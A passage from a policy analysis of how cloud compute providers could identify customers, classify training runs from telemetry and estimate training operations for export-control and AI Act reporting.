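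The list covers users who are located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. Since the exporter usually has no contract with these users, the rule requires it to get their names from the company receiving the chips or from another party to the transaction that knows them. The exporter must also submit a description of how the recipient screens its customers.

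If a chip company sells H200s to a Chinese cloud company that plans to rent them to 40 developers, the chip company can certify that it got the 40 names from the cloud company. It can't certify that the cloud company will never have another customer. BIS reserves the right to confirm the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, which is sensible because the list comes from an interested party.

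The November 2026 rule requires less detail about individual names but applies to data centres worldwide. According to the National Law Review, it also covers access through intermediaries, and suppliers' records of a data centre's checks should cover indirect as well as direct ownership. The monthly reports on chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries must identify the parties and their ultimate parents.

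Companies that only provide the building may also have to ask who uses the servers. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025) warned operators that host other people's servers that they could be liable if sanctioned users reach the machines through tenants or sub-tenants.

Both 2026 rules give the company that holds customers' names a strong reason to disclose them. If a Chinese data centre refuses, its supplier's application faces a presumption of denial, and the November rule's presumption of knowledge puts similar pressure on data centres elsewhere. A provider has less leverage when it reports on a training run, because the deal is already made. A provider that wants to name the developer behind a reseller should therefore make disclosure a condition of access, and its contract should let it inspect the reseller's file.

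### Training a model for someone else

A customer can identify itself truthfully and still be training a model for someone else. For example, a small American company with American owners and a real office might rent a cluster under its own name to train a model for a foreign firm. The company would pass every identity check, and the provider would never see the contract between the two companies.

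Section 7.308 covered such arrangements because it applied to transactions "by, for or on behalf of" a foreign person. In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS also warned that supplying chips to a data centre could require a licence if the data centre used them to train models "for or on behalf of" parties headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. Mondaq's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More 'High Probability'‑Based Enforcement* (2025) explains that the licence requirement depended on the supplier's knowledge of possible uses in military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

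The November 2026 rule no longer depends on a suspected weapons use. According to Jones Day, it also covers remote access that a customer uses to train or supply models for restricted companies. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as looking "through the direct customer". A data centre therefore needs to know its customer's name and whom the customer is working for.

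It can be hard to say when a developer is working for someone else. A company that pays for a model and receives its weights has clearly commissioned it. It is less clear whether an investor has done so by contributing a third of the cost in return for six months of early access. A business that later buys ordinary access to the finished model presumably hasn't. American regulators have already had trouble with the word "for". A 2023 rule restricted chips that were "for an entity" with headquarters in China, and many companies thought it didn't cover rented computing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now maintains that it always did, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

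A provider could avoid much of this by asking the customer two factual questions for the report: who has agreed to pay for the model, and who will receive its weights. The January 2026 rule has a similar provision. If the recipient of the chips rents them out, the exporter must verify that neither the recipient nor its customers will transfer weights trained on the chips to any user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees.

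The provider can only pass on the developer's answers, but it can compare them with its own records. A payment from an undisclosed company or administrator logins by a supposed client's staff would contradict a claim that the developer was working only for itself. The absence of such contradictions is weak evidence for the claim, because a careful client would pay through the developer and stay off the cluster.

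### When the provider is also the developer

A company that trains a model in its own data centre can fill in the identity field with certainty, but this adds very little because there is no outside customer to verify. Egan and Heim suggest that large technology companies might have to monitor and record their internal use under the same scheme, though they leave the details to further research. The most useful identity detail in such a report would be the subsidiary or team responsible for the run, since a large group may have several.

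The 2024 definition of a beneficial owner covers only individuals, so a cloud provider that owned 30% of a customer would not appear in that customer's list of owners. The provider could submit a complete identity section without disclosing its own stake.

Reports could easily include a field for ties between the provider and the customer. A provider's own records show whether it holds shares in the customer, has a seat on its board, lends it money or supplies computing credits in place of cash. These are among the most reliable records a provider has, and an official who knows about the ties can judge how much independent confirmation the report provides. If the provider and the customer are the same company, the official would have to seek confirmation elsewhere, for instance from the chip supplier or an outside auditor.

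An independence test that BIS wrote for another purpose would suit an auditor who checks a report by a company that is both provider and developer. Under the January 2026 rule, a laboratory that tests H200-class chips before export may have no ownership or financial stake in any party to the transaction, and may earn nothing from the export except its testing fee. Most cloud providers would fail this test even when they only supply compute, because they profit from the customer's use.

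### A statement that a provider could sign

A provider that rents directly to a developer could truthfully sign something like this:

> On 3 March we signed a contract for this capacity with Example Labs Ltd, a company registered in Ireland. On 20 February we compared its name, registration number and registered office with the Irish company register and found no discrepancy. Example Labs declared that the two people in Annex A are its only beneficial owners and that it has no parent company. We inspected both passports, but we have no independent evidence that the list is complete. Example Labs also declared that it is training the model for itself. We compared this with the payment and access records in Annex B, and to the best of our knowledge it is not acting for anyone else. We own no shares in Example Labs and have no financial interest in it beyond this contract.

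If a reseller stood between the provider and the developer, the provider would name the reseller in the first paragraph. Another paragraph would give the developer's name as the reseller reported it, along with any part of the reseller's file that the provider had inspected.

The phrase "to the best of our knowledge" could give providers an incentive to know little. The annexes reduce this risk because an official can see which checks the provider made and ask why it omitted others. A regulator could also adopt the presumption in the November rule, so that a provider whose customer refused to answer would have to report the refusal and could not sign the third paragraph.

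The precise wording matters because Section 7.309 of the 2024 proposal prohibited false or misleading statements to the Department. Civil penalties could reach $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. A wilful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

The same section treated a statement as continuing in effect until the person who made it notified the Department. This fits poorly with section 7.308, which requires correcting only what was inaccurate when filed. If Example Labs gained a new owner in May, the provider would have no error to correct under section 7.308, but it might still be asserting the old list of owners under the other section. A final rule could resolve this by requiring the provider to report a change of owner within a fixed number of days after learning of it.

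## Whether the job is a training run

A provider can know who its customer is without knowing what the customer is doing with the machines. Even a minimal report implies that the customer is training a model, and the provider must infer this from how much hardware the job uses and how that hardware behaves.

### What a provider can observe from outside

A provider's billing and maintenance records already show a job's size, length, power draw and network traffic. The provider also knows which machines share a network and could therefore work on the same job. Its switches distinguish traffic between machines from traffic entering or leaving the cluster. If the customer uses the provider's storage, the provider also knows how much data is read and written, and when.

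These signals usually differ between pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data, and later use, when the model answers users' questions.

| Signal | Large-scale pre-training | Serving a finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Tens of thousands working on one job | Possibly as many, but in small independent groups |
| Job length | Weeks or months | Open-ended |
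| Traffic between machines | Heavy, in a repeating pattern | Mostly within each group |
| Traffic with the outside world | Little | Constant, as questions arrive and answers leave |
| Storage | Training data in, saved copies of the weights out at intervals | Weights in, when the service starts |
| Power draw | High, with a regular dip | Irregular, following demand |

The regular dip in power comes from how developers divide the work. Each accelerator processes its own share of the data, then all of them exchange results so that every copy of the weights changes in the same way. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a cycle of about a second in which the accelerators compute at high power and then communicate at lower power. In the published measurements it relies on, computing fills 55–80% of the cycle and the draw falls by around 30% during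 the exchange. Because the accelerators work in step, their dips coincide, and a meter for the whole building can detect them. A service has no such rhythm, since requests arrive at random and the software regroups them at every step.

Training also leaves a trace in each chip's power use. Each training step ends with an update to the model's weights, a stage that inference lacks. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the chip's power use dips briefly during this update. Memory speed limits the update, so the chip does less arithmetic.

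A single set of readings is rarely enough to tell training from other work. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tried 286 configurations of non-training work on an Nvidia H100. In 101 of them, the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic fell within the range for training. Processing a long prompt gave almost the same ratio as training. A provider therefore has to watch how the readings change over time.

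### How a provider would classify a job

The coarsest method that Heim and colleagues describe uses only the order and the invoice. A customer that rents tens of thousands of accelerators on a fast network is much more likely than others to be planning a large training run. The provider can also tell from the size and length of the rental whether a run above a given size was possible, which rules out nearly all customers.

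For the few that remain, they outline a fuller procedure:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently. The list may be short, because providers tend to specialise.
2. It runs or simulates known jobs on each configuration and records network, power and similar data.
3. From these examples it sets thresholds or builds a classifier, a program that sorts jobs into types.
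4. It asks each customer with access to such a configuration to declare what it is doing, runs the classifier on the job, and investigates further where the result is uncertain.

Heim and colleagues think providers can probably tell whether a job is a training run. They cite classifiers that distinguished AI jobs across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, using a dataset of more than 3,000 jobs. But they warn that researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware, and that a 5% error rate may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

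Classifying a job as training gives the provider very little information about the model, which is a problem for any rule that depends on what a model can do. The 2024 proposal covered models with capabilities that could help in cyberattacks, but Lu (2025) points out in *Compute Monitoring*, a Harvard Journal of Law and Technology article, that the draft did not specify how anyone would determine whether a model had them. A provider might recognise from power and network data that a customer is training something large, but not whether the model will be good at writing malware. It can sign a report that a run exists only if the rule defines the run by its size.

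### How accurate classification is

Rahman and Tajdari used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power draw and memory use. They collected nine kinds of reading once a second across 1,404 runs on nine chip models. The runs included training, inference, and work unrelated to AI, such as video rendering and cryptocurrency mining.

Their classifier judged thirty seconds of a job at a time and correctly decided whether it was training in 98.2% of cases. It missed about 1% of the training and wrongly flagged about 3% of everything else as training. Detection was worse when the researchers disguised training in ways that were new to the classifier, and fell to 43% in the hardest cases.

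Even a 3% false-alarm rate is a problem because few jobs are large training runs. Suppose 200 customers have large allocations, and five of them are training a model while the rest run inference. If the same rate held for whole jobs, the classifier would flag the five and about six of the other 195, so more than half of the provider's reports would be wrong. Monitoring jobs for longer helps if the errors are random, but a customer whose ordinary work resembles training would trigger a false alarm every day.

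Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current from outside the chip, where the customer's software cannot falsify the reading. They clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. A provider would have to fit such a probe to every accelerator it monitored.

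One meter for a whole building would be much cheaper, and Kimpson and colleagues tested that idea on simulated power data. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data. That rate would mean about three false alarms a day, so they also combined the results over longer periods. In 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, the combined test raised three false alarms. However, the method detects a regular cycle in power use, and they warn that bulk inference, in which a customer puts a large batch of questions through a model at full speed, may have a similar cycle.

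All this evidence comes from jobs much smaller than the runs a government would want to hear about. Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight accelerators per job, and their inference jobs did not include a service with many simultaneous users. They expect training across many machines to remain distinctive because it needs so much communication, but they did not test this. According to Kimpson and colleagues, power measurements from whole facilities are proprietary, so providers are probably the only companies that could test classification at that scale. Until they publish results, a provider's classification is an estimate, and its report should give the method and the known error rate.

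### Reinforcement learning

None of these three studies included reinforcement learning among its training jobs. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers to a set of problems, a program scores them, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Developers use the method after pre-training, particularly to improve a model's reasoning. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that pre-training uses most of its computing on a fixed body of data, whereas reinforcement learning has to generate new answers after each update.

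Writing answers is inference, and it takes up most of the time. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports that it took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers could be up to 16,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). With answers of 32,000 tokens or more, the share passed 95%. *SortedRL* (2026) gives a lower figure, 70% of computing resources at 16,000 tokens. For the larger of the two models in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), writing took nearly 13 of the about 15 minutes in a typical step.

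A provider that recorded five or thirty seconds of such a job would usually catch the model writing. Its classifier would probably label the job inference, which is what the job would be doing during those seconds. The one-second cycle of ordinary training could appear only in the short updates between rounds of writing.

Over several hours, the job should still look different from a service that runs a model for the public. It repeatedly updates the model's weights, has to send the new weights to the accelerators that generate the next answers, and keeps most of the answers inside the cluster. But a customer testing a finished model on a large set of questions also keeps the answers inside the cluster, and the accuracy figures above don't show how well a classifier could tell such a test from training.

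Reinforcement learning can use a large amount of computing. In the CantoneseLLM project, it used 1,697 chip-hours, compared with 327 for all other training stages combined. The project started from existing models, so the ratio would be much lower for a developer that pre-trained its own.

A drafter therefore has to decide whether the computing used to generate answers counts as training. It should, because the developer uses it to produce the final weights, and leaving it out would hide a growing part of development. But counting it makes reporting harder for the provider, since much of what it must report looks like inference. Ansari warns that as training and inference become more alike, the distinction between them may stop being a reliable boundary for governance.

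### Encryption, bare metal and contract terms

How much a provider can see also depends on what it has sold. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer encryption for stored data and data in transit, and customers can keep the keys themselves, according to Lu. All three also sell confidential computing, which isolates a job even from the cloud company. Amazon's staff can maintain such machines only through a limited set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data.

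Confidential computing does not hide the number of accelerators, the length of the rental or the power draw. The volume and timing of network traffic also remain visible, because encrypted messages still cross the provider's switches. Confidential computing may block some readings from inside the machine, depending on what the hardware lets the operator collect. It might eventually help the provider, since Heim and colleagues mention early work on proving how much computing a training job used.

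A developer that leases a dedicated cluster for a large training run may well rent it as bare metal, meaning that it gets whole machines and installs its own operating system. Rahman and Tajdari's results for cloud customers assume that the customer controls its own programs but not the underlying system. That assumption fails on bare metal, where the customer could switch off or falsify readings that pass through its software. The provider would then have to rely on its power meters, network switches and storage systems.

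Contract terms add a legal barrier. Lu reports that Amazon promises not to access or use customer content without consent, and discloses it only when the law requires. Microsoft denies its staff access to customer data by default and says it builds no back doors. Google's terms are less explicit and allow it to process customer data to provide, secure and monitor its services. These promises cover content, so a provider can still count chip-hours and read its own power meters. Heim and colleagues think that providers would need to explain in their terms which measurements they collect and why, but that this would not be a large change from current practice.

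### When monitoring becomes a government search

The US Constitution may also limit what the government can require. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, but it does not restrict a private company that searches its customers' files for its own reasons. Lu argues that if a company searches mainly to help the government, a court would treat it as the government's agent, and the search would have to meet the same constitutional standard as a police search.

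The Supreme Court has set no clear test for this, and the appeals courts differ. Several ask whether the government knew of and accepted the search, and whether the company meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. The Sixth and Eighth Circuits ask whether the company performed a public function, whether the government compelled it, and whether the two cooperated. Any one of these is enough.

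Most of the relevant cases concern online services that scan for images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires the services to report such images when they find them, but not to search for them. In *United States v. Miller*, the Sixth Circuit relied on this difference when it held that Google was not a government agent. In *United States v. Bebris*, the Seventh Circuit accepted Facebook's statement that it had its own business reason to scan.

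Lu finds no public sign that cloud companies examine the details of the models their customers train. If a new law forced them to start, they would struggle to claim a business reason for it, and a court could then decide that they were searching on the government's behalf.

The argument is much weaker for information a provider already has. Under the third-party doctrine, the Fourth Amendment generally does not protect information that people voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to the telephone numbers a customer had dialled. Lu expects courts to treat computing purchases and usage logs the same way, but to keep protecting encrypted content. If so, a rule requiring providers to report allocations would raise few Fourth Amendment problems, even if a court considered the providers government agents.

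Lu also thinks the 2024 draft would not have made providers government agents, because it required them to report what they knew and did not order them to monitor anyone. That is probably right, but the draft counted deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, which would have given a cautious provider a reason to investigate. In Lu's account, the *Miller* court distinguished a duty to report from a law that would "compel or encourage" searching, and a customer could argue that the draft encouraged searching.

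Power readings are harder to classify. If a provider already collects them for maintenance, they resemble ordinary business records. If it installs sensors only because a regulator demands them, it is harder to argue that it collects the readings for its own purposes. The closest precedent Lu discusses is *Kyllo v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court held that the police had searched a house by measuring its heat from outside. The decision rested mainly on the special protection of the home, so it may not help a company that rents space in someone else's data centre.

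Part of the argument for protecting content is also unsettled. Courts have not decided whether customers have a reasonable expectation of privacy in encrypted cloud data, and they disagree on whether accepting a provider's terms of service counts as consent to a search. No American duty to report training runs has reached the courts, so Lu's conclusions are still predictions.

Lu raises a separate problem under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to force people to speak. Courts usually allow a government to require plain facts from a business, but a requirement to give opinions is more vulnerable to legal challenge. This favours report fields such as the number of accelerators over a provider's view of whether a model is dangerous.

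### Choosing the trigger

A reporting rule could rely on the customer's declaration, the provider's knowledge or the size of the allocation.

| Trigger | What the provider would sign | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's declaration | The customer told us that it is training a model | A customer that lies or stays silent prevents the report |
| Provider's knowledge | We know, or think it highly probable, that the customer is training a model | Providers with the same data can reach different conclusions |
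| Size of the allocation | We gave the customer this many accelerators for this long | Many of the reports will concern inference |

If providers report only the training runs that customers declare, a customer can avoid a report by not declaring a run. The provider could reduce this problem by checking declarations against its own measurements. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a way to do this without examples of training, by recording the current of one H200 while it was idle or running inference and then flagging anything that differed from those recordings. The method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples of undeclared training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

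The test used a very small model on a single accelerator, and its success depended on good reference recordings. When Kimpson left idle periods out of the recordings, the alarm stayed on for almost all the time the chip was idle, which a provider would notice immediately. If the recordings already included training, the method could miss later training without warning. A provider would therefore have to know what was running when it made the recordings, which is difficult on a machine the customer controls.

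A knowledge trigger requires the provider to certify a conclusion. If its classifier rates a job as 85% likely to be training, the provider has to decide whether that is "highly probable", a term for which the 2024 draft gave no figure. A company that runs a good classifier would also have more duties than a competitor that runs none. The trigger is still a useful supplement, for example when a customer states in a contract or support request that it is training a model, because the provider can then cite the document.

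The allocation is the easiest trigger for a provider to attest to, because its own orders and invoices record it. It works equally well for reinforcement learning, encrypted jobs and bare metal, and it requires no monitoring beyond billing. The threshold would be a number of accelerators for a set period, or the number of operations they could perform in that time. The drawback is that the government would also receive reports on large services that do no training. Heim and colleagues expect few customers to have access to enough computing power to train a frontier model, so the number of such reports should be manageable. A customer that divided a run among several providers could still stay below the threshold at each one.

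The best rule would use the allocation to decide who files a report and then ask separately what the job was. A provider could sign an entry like this:

> From 10 March to 30 June we allocated 40,000 H100 accelerators on one network to Example Labs Ltd, enough for a training run above the reporting threshold. On 3 March, Example Labs declared that it would use them to train a language model. Our power and network records are consistent with pre-training until late May. We could not classify the job after that. The method and its error rate are in Annex C. We did not examine code or data.

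If Example Labs had declared that it was only running inference, the provider would report both the declaration and the records that contradicted it. The provider would not have to decide which was right, and an official could ask the developer about the conflict.

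## The estimate of operations

Besides naming the customer and the job, a report has to give the job's size. In 2024, BIS wanted a single estimated number of operations but prescribed no method for estimating it. A provider can use its invoices to calculate the maximum number of operations a customer could have run. The true number is lower and depends on how efficiently the customer's software uses the chips, which the provider usually can't see.

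### The formula

The number of operations in a run is the product of four factors:

operations = accelerators × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models (2025) give developers this formula. The AI Act calls a model's developer its "provider", which is different from a compute provider. The Commission released the final guidelines on 18 July 2025, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final versions by the law firm Orrick. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula. The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, published this study by outside experts, who don't speak for the Commission.

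| Factor | Where a compute provider gets it | Kind of information |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | Orders and allocation logs | Provider record |
| Seconds | Invoices and allocation logs | Provider record |
| Peak operations per second | The chip maker's datasheet | Published, but it varies with the number format the customer chooses |
| Utilisation | Measurements, if the provider takes them | Provider estimate at best, otherwise a customer statement |

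Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each chip can perform about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second. Multiplying these three numbers gives a maximum of about 1.54 × 10^26 operations, which the customer would reach only if every chip worked at its peak speed for the whole period. At 35% utilisation, the run uses about 5.4 × 10^25 operations. It passes 10^26 only if utilisation exceeds 65%.

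Providers can do the same calculation in chip-hours, which they already bill for. One H100 can perform at most about 3.56 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so a customer needs at least 28 million H100 chip-hours to reach 10^26. The customer in the example bought 43.2 million chip-hours.

Chip-hours also account for changes in the number of chips allocated. The Commission tells developers to apply the formula separately to each period in which the number of chips is constant and add the results. If the customer gave back half its chips after 60 days, the total would fall to 36 million chip-hours and the ceiling to about 1.28 × 10^26.

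### Which peak speed to use

Even the chip's published speed needs care, because a datasheet lists several speeds for the same chip. A chip calculates faster but less precisely when it stores each number in fewer bits. According to Erben and colleagues, developers who disclose their methods mostly train with 16-bit numbers, though some have begun to use 8-bit ones.

NVIDIA (2024) lists the H100's 16-bit speed as 2,000 trillion operations a second in its datasheet, but notes that this figure assumes "sparsity" and that the speed is half as high without it. Another edition of the datasheet lists the more exact figure of 1,979 trillion. The example and the Commission both use half of that, 9.89 × 10^14.

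Sparsity is a technique in which the developer sets half of a model's weights to zero in a regular pattern so that the chip can skip them. The job finishes sooner because the chip performs fewer operations. Erben and colleagues recommend counting only operations on nonzero weights, so the correct figure is half the chip's advertised speed with sparsity. A provider that used the full advertised speed would double its upper bound on the number of operations.

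The ceiling also depends on the version of the chip. NVIDIA sells the H100 as a module for dense servers (SXM) and as a slower card for ordinary ones (PCIe). The card's 16-bit speed without sparsity is about 757 trillion operations a second, a quarter less than the module's. With 20,000 cards, the ceiling would be 1.18 × 10^26 operations. If a report listed the accelerator only as "H100", an official would not know which speed to use.

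The customer's choice of number format is a bigger difficulty. With 8-bit numbers, the module's peak doubles to 1,979 trillion operations a second and the ceiling in the example rises to about 3.1 × 10^26. At 35% utilisation, the run would then use 1.08 × 10^26 operations and cross the threshold with the same chips and 90 days. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision, as do Erben and colleagues.

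A provider that can't see which number format the customer uses should state the ceiling on operations for both 16-bit and 8-bit numbers. Only the 8-bit figure is a true maximum, but it is twice what a customer training in 16 bits could reach. For developers whose jobs share chips but use different formats, Erben and colleagues similarly suggest using the peak speed of the smallest format and accepting that the total may be too high.

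### How close a run comes to the peak

Accelerators never train a large model at full speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for another calculation to finish. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation for language models between 20% and 60%, citing a 2022 analysis by the research institute Epoch AI. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, and Heim and colleagues assumed 34%.

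Meta's well-documented training run for Llama 3.1 405B fits this range. It used 16,384 H100s, and Erben and colleagues estimate that it took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. At full 16-bit speed, those chips would need 27 days. If the run lasted two to four months, which Erben and colleagues describe as usual for leading models, its utilisation was between 23% and 45%. The customer in the example is therefore unlikely to achieve the 65% needed to reach the threshold, though the published evidence is too old to rule it out on the newest clusters.

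A provider can get a better figure than an industry range by taking measurements. Accelerators have counters that record how many instructions they execute, although reading them may require the manufacturer's software. A provider can also measure how much data moves between a chip and its memory. Heim and colleagues think such measurements can be very precise, but they call the result an upper bound because a counter records every operation, including any that were not part of the training run.

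The word "utilisation" can mislead, because many monitoring tools use it for the share of time in which a chip was doing any work. A chip can be busy 95% of the time and still perform only a third of the arithmetic it is capable of. A provider that put 95% into the formula would report 1.46 × 10^26 operations for the example, nearly three times the likely amount.

Power readings are a poor measure of arithmetic because a chip's power draw does not rise in proportion to its output, but they are better for finding idle time. An H100 module is rated at a maximum of 700 watts, so 20,000 of them draw up to 14 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. If the meter stayed at idle level for two weeks, the provider could attach the readings and exclude those weeks from the calculation, which would lower the ceiling to about 1.3 × 10^26 operations.

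### Ceiling or point estimate

A provider can attest to an upper limit on the number of operations because it can document every factor in the calculation. Its invoices record the chips and hours, and the chips' peak speed is public. The statement is false only if the provider miscounted or took the speed from the wrong line of the datasheet.

A point estimate is almost certain to be wrong. With billing data alone, the provider knows only that utilisation was probably between 20% and 60%. It could report the middle of that range, 40%, which gives 6.2 × 10^25 operations, but the true figure might be 50% higher or lower. Under the unqualified certificate in the 2024 proposal, a company officer would have had to attest that this number was "true, correct, and complete".

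The Commission is more forgiving of developers. They may use any method if, in their best judgement, the total is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure, and they must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. A provider that worked from invoices could not honestly claim even that accuracy. Because of this margin, a developer that reports 8 × 10^24 operations may have used 1.04 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, and still have complied with the guidance on estimation.

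A ceiling overstates the operations in nearly every run. How much an official can conclude from it depends on its size. This table uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, assumes 16-bit numbers, and applies the range of 20% to 60%.

| Ceiling | What an official can conclude |
|---|---|
| Below 10^26 | The customer did not pass the threshold on these machines |
| 10^26 to 1.7 × 10^26 | It passed the threshold only if utilisation was above the usual range |
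| 1.7 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26 | It may have passed the threshold, and the official needs the developer's figure |
| Above 5 × 10^26 | It almost certainly passed the threshold if it used the whole allocation for one run |

Requiring a report whenever the ceiling exceeds 10^26 operations would cover some runs a fifth of that size. A government that wanted fewer reports could raise the trigger to a ceiling of 1.7 × 10^26, but it would then miss an unusually efficient run.

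The provider should still give a range below the ceiling, because it knows the normal utilisation of its own machines better than an official does. It should say whether it measured or assumed that utilisation.

### Counting from the model's design

The developer can count operations without looking at the hardware at all. For each token of training data, the forward pass through the model, which produces a prediction, takes about two operations per weight. The backward pass, which works out the corrections, takes about four. The total for a language model is therefore roughly:

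operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion weights on 22.5 trillion tokens takes about 5.4 × 10^25 operations, the same as in the example at 35% utilisation. A developer that trains on the same data several times counts every pass. One model in the Commission's examples went through its data 164 times.

The short formula needs adjusting for some models. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, so the developer counts only those. If the developer freezes part of a model, each frozen weight takes four operations per token instead of six. Very long training texts add work that the formula ignores. This extra work made little difference for Llama 3.1 405B, for which Erben and colleagues compared the short formula's 3.8 × 10^25 operations with a detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%.

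The developer can make this calculation before training and can see how much each technique contributed. The provider can't, because it doesn't know the number of weights or tokens, which developers often treat as trade secrets. If the provider reports a total from this method, it is relying on what the customer told it.

### How the two counts check each other

An official can divide the developer's total by the provider's ceiling to get the utilisation that the developer's claim implies. This doesn't require anyone to show the provider the model's design. In the example, where the 16-bit ceiling is 1.54 × 10^26, three possible declared totals would lead to quite different conversations.

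| Developer declares | Implied utilisation | What the official might make of it |
|---|---|---|
| 5.4 × 10^25 | 35% | Normal for a large run |
| 10^25 | 6.5% | Too low for one run, so the official should ask what else the chips were doing |
| 2 × 10^26 | 130% | Impossible at 16 bits, so the developer trained with 8-bit numbers, used other machines as well or made a mistake |

Comparing the developer's count with the provider's records can reveal that the provider used the wrong peak speed or that the developer left out a large part of its work.

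Erben and colleagues want developers to report both a hardware-based and a design-based figure. They compared the two for 23 models with enough published information and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They recommend using the geometric mean (the square root of the product) to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. In their annex they write "harmonic mean" instead, but when the figures differ by a factor of 1.4, the two means differ by little more than 1%.

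They would treat a gap of more than tenfold as implausible and as evidence of non-compliance. That is generous, since the average gap is 1.4-fold. The provider's records allow a stricter test because utilisation usually falls within a threefold range.

Erben and colleagues concede that comparing two figures from the same developer can't expose fraud, since a developer willing to falsify one can falsify the other to match. The provider's invoices are valuable here because the developer didn't write them.

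### The Joint Research Centre study on verification

Erben and colleagues devote a chapter to how the EU could check training totals. They distinguish between developers who understate the computation they used and developers who do not declare a run at all.

A regulator could check for understated totals by comparing the developer's figures with each other and with the provider's records, or by estimating from the energy used in training how many hours the hardware ran. A provider could tell the regulator what type of job a customer ran and estimate its size from billing data or measurements. Erben and colleagues stress that either method gives only an upper bound, and that a precise figure would require combining several kinds of measurement.

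Erben and colleagues consider this technically feasible because providers already gather much of the data. The legal side is harder. The EU's AI Act lets the regulator demand documents from developers, but they find the regulator's authority to obtain data from cloud providers unclear. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or cooperate with other governments. Erben and colleagues therefore raise the possibility of a voluntary scheme, in which developers ask their providers for the records and submit them as proof of compliance.

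A voluntary scheme would help honest developers back up their figures, but a developer that had understated its total would not ask for a report. A regulator could question developers that submit no report, though it would still have only their word.

To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators:

- require providers to identify customers with very large allocations;
- keep a map of large clusters and their owners, using public reports, disclosures by chip sellers and, as a last resort, satellite images or other remote monitoring;
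- estimate a model's training computation from its scores on standard tests;
- protect employees who report violations.

Test scores are the weakest of these. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability about threefold each year. An official comparing a new model with last year's could therefore mistake an efficient developer for one that had hidden two-thirds of its computation. Erben and colleagues also discuss building activity logs into chips, which could expose both problems, but the technology is not yet available.

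### What belongs in a run's total

So far the example has treated everything the customer did in 90 days as one training run. Customers also use their chips for experiments, tests and repairs, and they do some of the work on a model elsewhere. The AI Act's threshold applies to "cumulative" computation, and the Commission's general rule is that developers should count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. The Commission's more specific guidance often does not match what a provider can count.

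| Activity | Must the developer count it? | Is it in the provider's figure? |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Yes | Yes, if it ran on the reported machines |
| Fine-tuning before release | Yes | Only if it ran on those machines in the reported period |
| Generating synthetic data, meaning training material that a model writes | Yes, unless the data is publicly accessible | Only if it ran on those machines |
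| Earlier training of weights that the developer reuses | Yes | Usually not |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No | Yes, if it ran on those machines |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No | Yes, if they ran on those machines |
| Training a separate model that scores or teaches the main one | No | Yes, if it ran on those machines |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No | Yes |

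Some entries in the right-hand column make the provider's figure too high and others make it too low. The provider can't correct for them, because it can see that chips are in use but not what they are used for. For example, it still bills for the hours lost when a run crashes and restarts from a saved copy. Suppose the customer in the worked example spent the last 20 of its 90 days on evaluations and an abandoned experiment. It would properly declare about 4.2 × 10^25 operations, and the implied utilisation would be 27%. That still looks normal, so honest differences of this size would not raise suspicion.

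Synthetic data can make a much larger difference. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission wants it to count the computation for all 100, unless the data is public. Erben and colleagues instead recommend leaving out the computation for data that could be reused to train other models, partly because it is hard to tell from a dataset whether a model wrote it. However, they acknowledge that the recitals of the AI Act list synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

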